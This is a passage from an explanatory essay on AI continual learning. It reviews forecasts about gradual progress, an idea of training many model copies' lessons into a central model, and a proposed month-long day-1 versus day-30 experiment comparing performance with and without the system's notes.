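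Patel also predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be progress but not a full solution. Anthropic's dreaming roughly fits that description, whatever the company calls it, and The Memory Company uses the phrase "continual learning" for its notes. He expected progress to be as gradual as the improvement of in-context learning since GPT-3. So far his forecast has been more accurate than Douglas's, though a forecast of gradual progress is easier to get right. His estimate of five to ten years can't be tested before the 2030s.

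He eventually expects a much bigger change than a better notes file. Following a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge, he describes many copies of a model doing different jobs and bringing back what they learn, which developers would regularly train into a central model. The system's knowledge of accountancy could eventually exceed any accountant's. But it would have to solve every problem in this section at once, because the central model would need to learn from thousands of jobs without forgetting, reject false lessons, keep each client's information confidential, and pass its safety tests again after every update.

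### Day 1 and day 30

We could learn more about lasting learning from one experiment than from any of the results so far. A company would give an AI system a real job for a month, such as handling a small firm's invoices, and have people correct it as they would a new employee. Nobody would change its tools or instructions or replace it with a newer model during the month, but it could change its own notes and, if it had a way to, its own weights. It would be tested on day 1 and day 30 with two sets of new tasks, equally difficult. On day 30 it would do the tasks twice, once with its notes and once without, starting both times from the same saved copy so that the first attempt couldn't help the second.

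Suppose the system scores 50% on day 1 and 70% on day 30 with its notes. If it falls back to 50% without the notes, all its lasting learning was in them, as must be the case when the weights are frozen. If it still scores 65% without them, most of the improvement is in the weights, and the testers should check whether its German has got worse. If it instead scores 50% on day 1 and on day 30 both with and without its notes, it has learned nothing that lasts.

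A tester would need at least two hundred tasks each time to detect an improvement of ten points reliably, because results vary by chance. When Jayaram and colleagues ran the same system twice on the same 168 tasks, about 32 of the results changed. The tasks on day 30 would also have to be new, because the banking experiment did not show whether the agent had become better at the work or had just met the same customers before.

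A human trainee should do the same job for the same month. She would probably do somewhat worse on day 30 without her notebook, but nobody would expect her to do as poorly as on her first morning.
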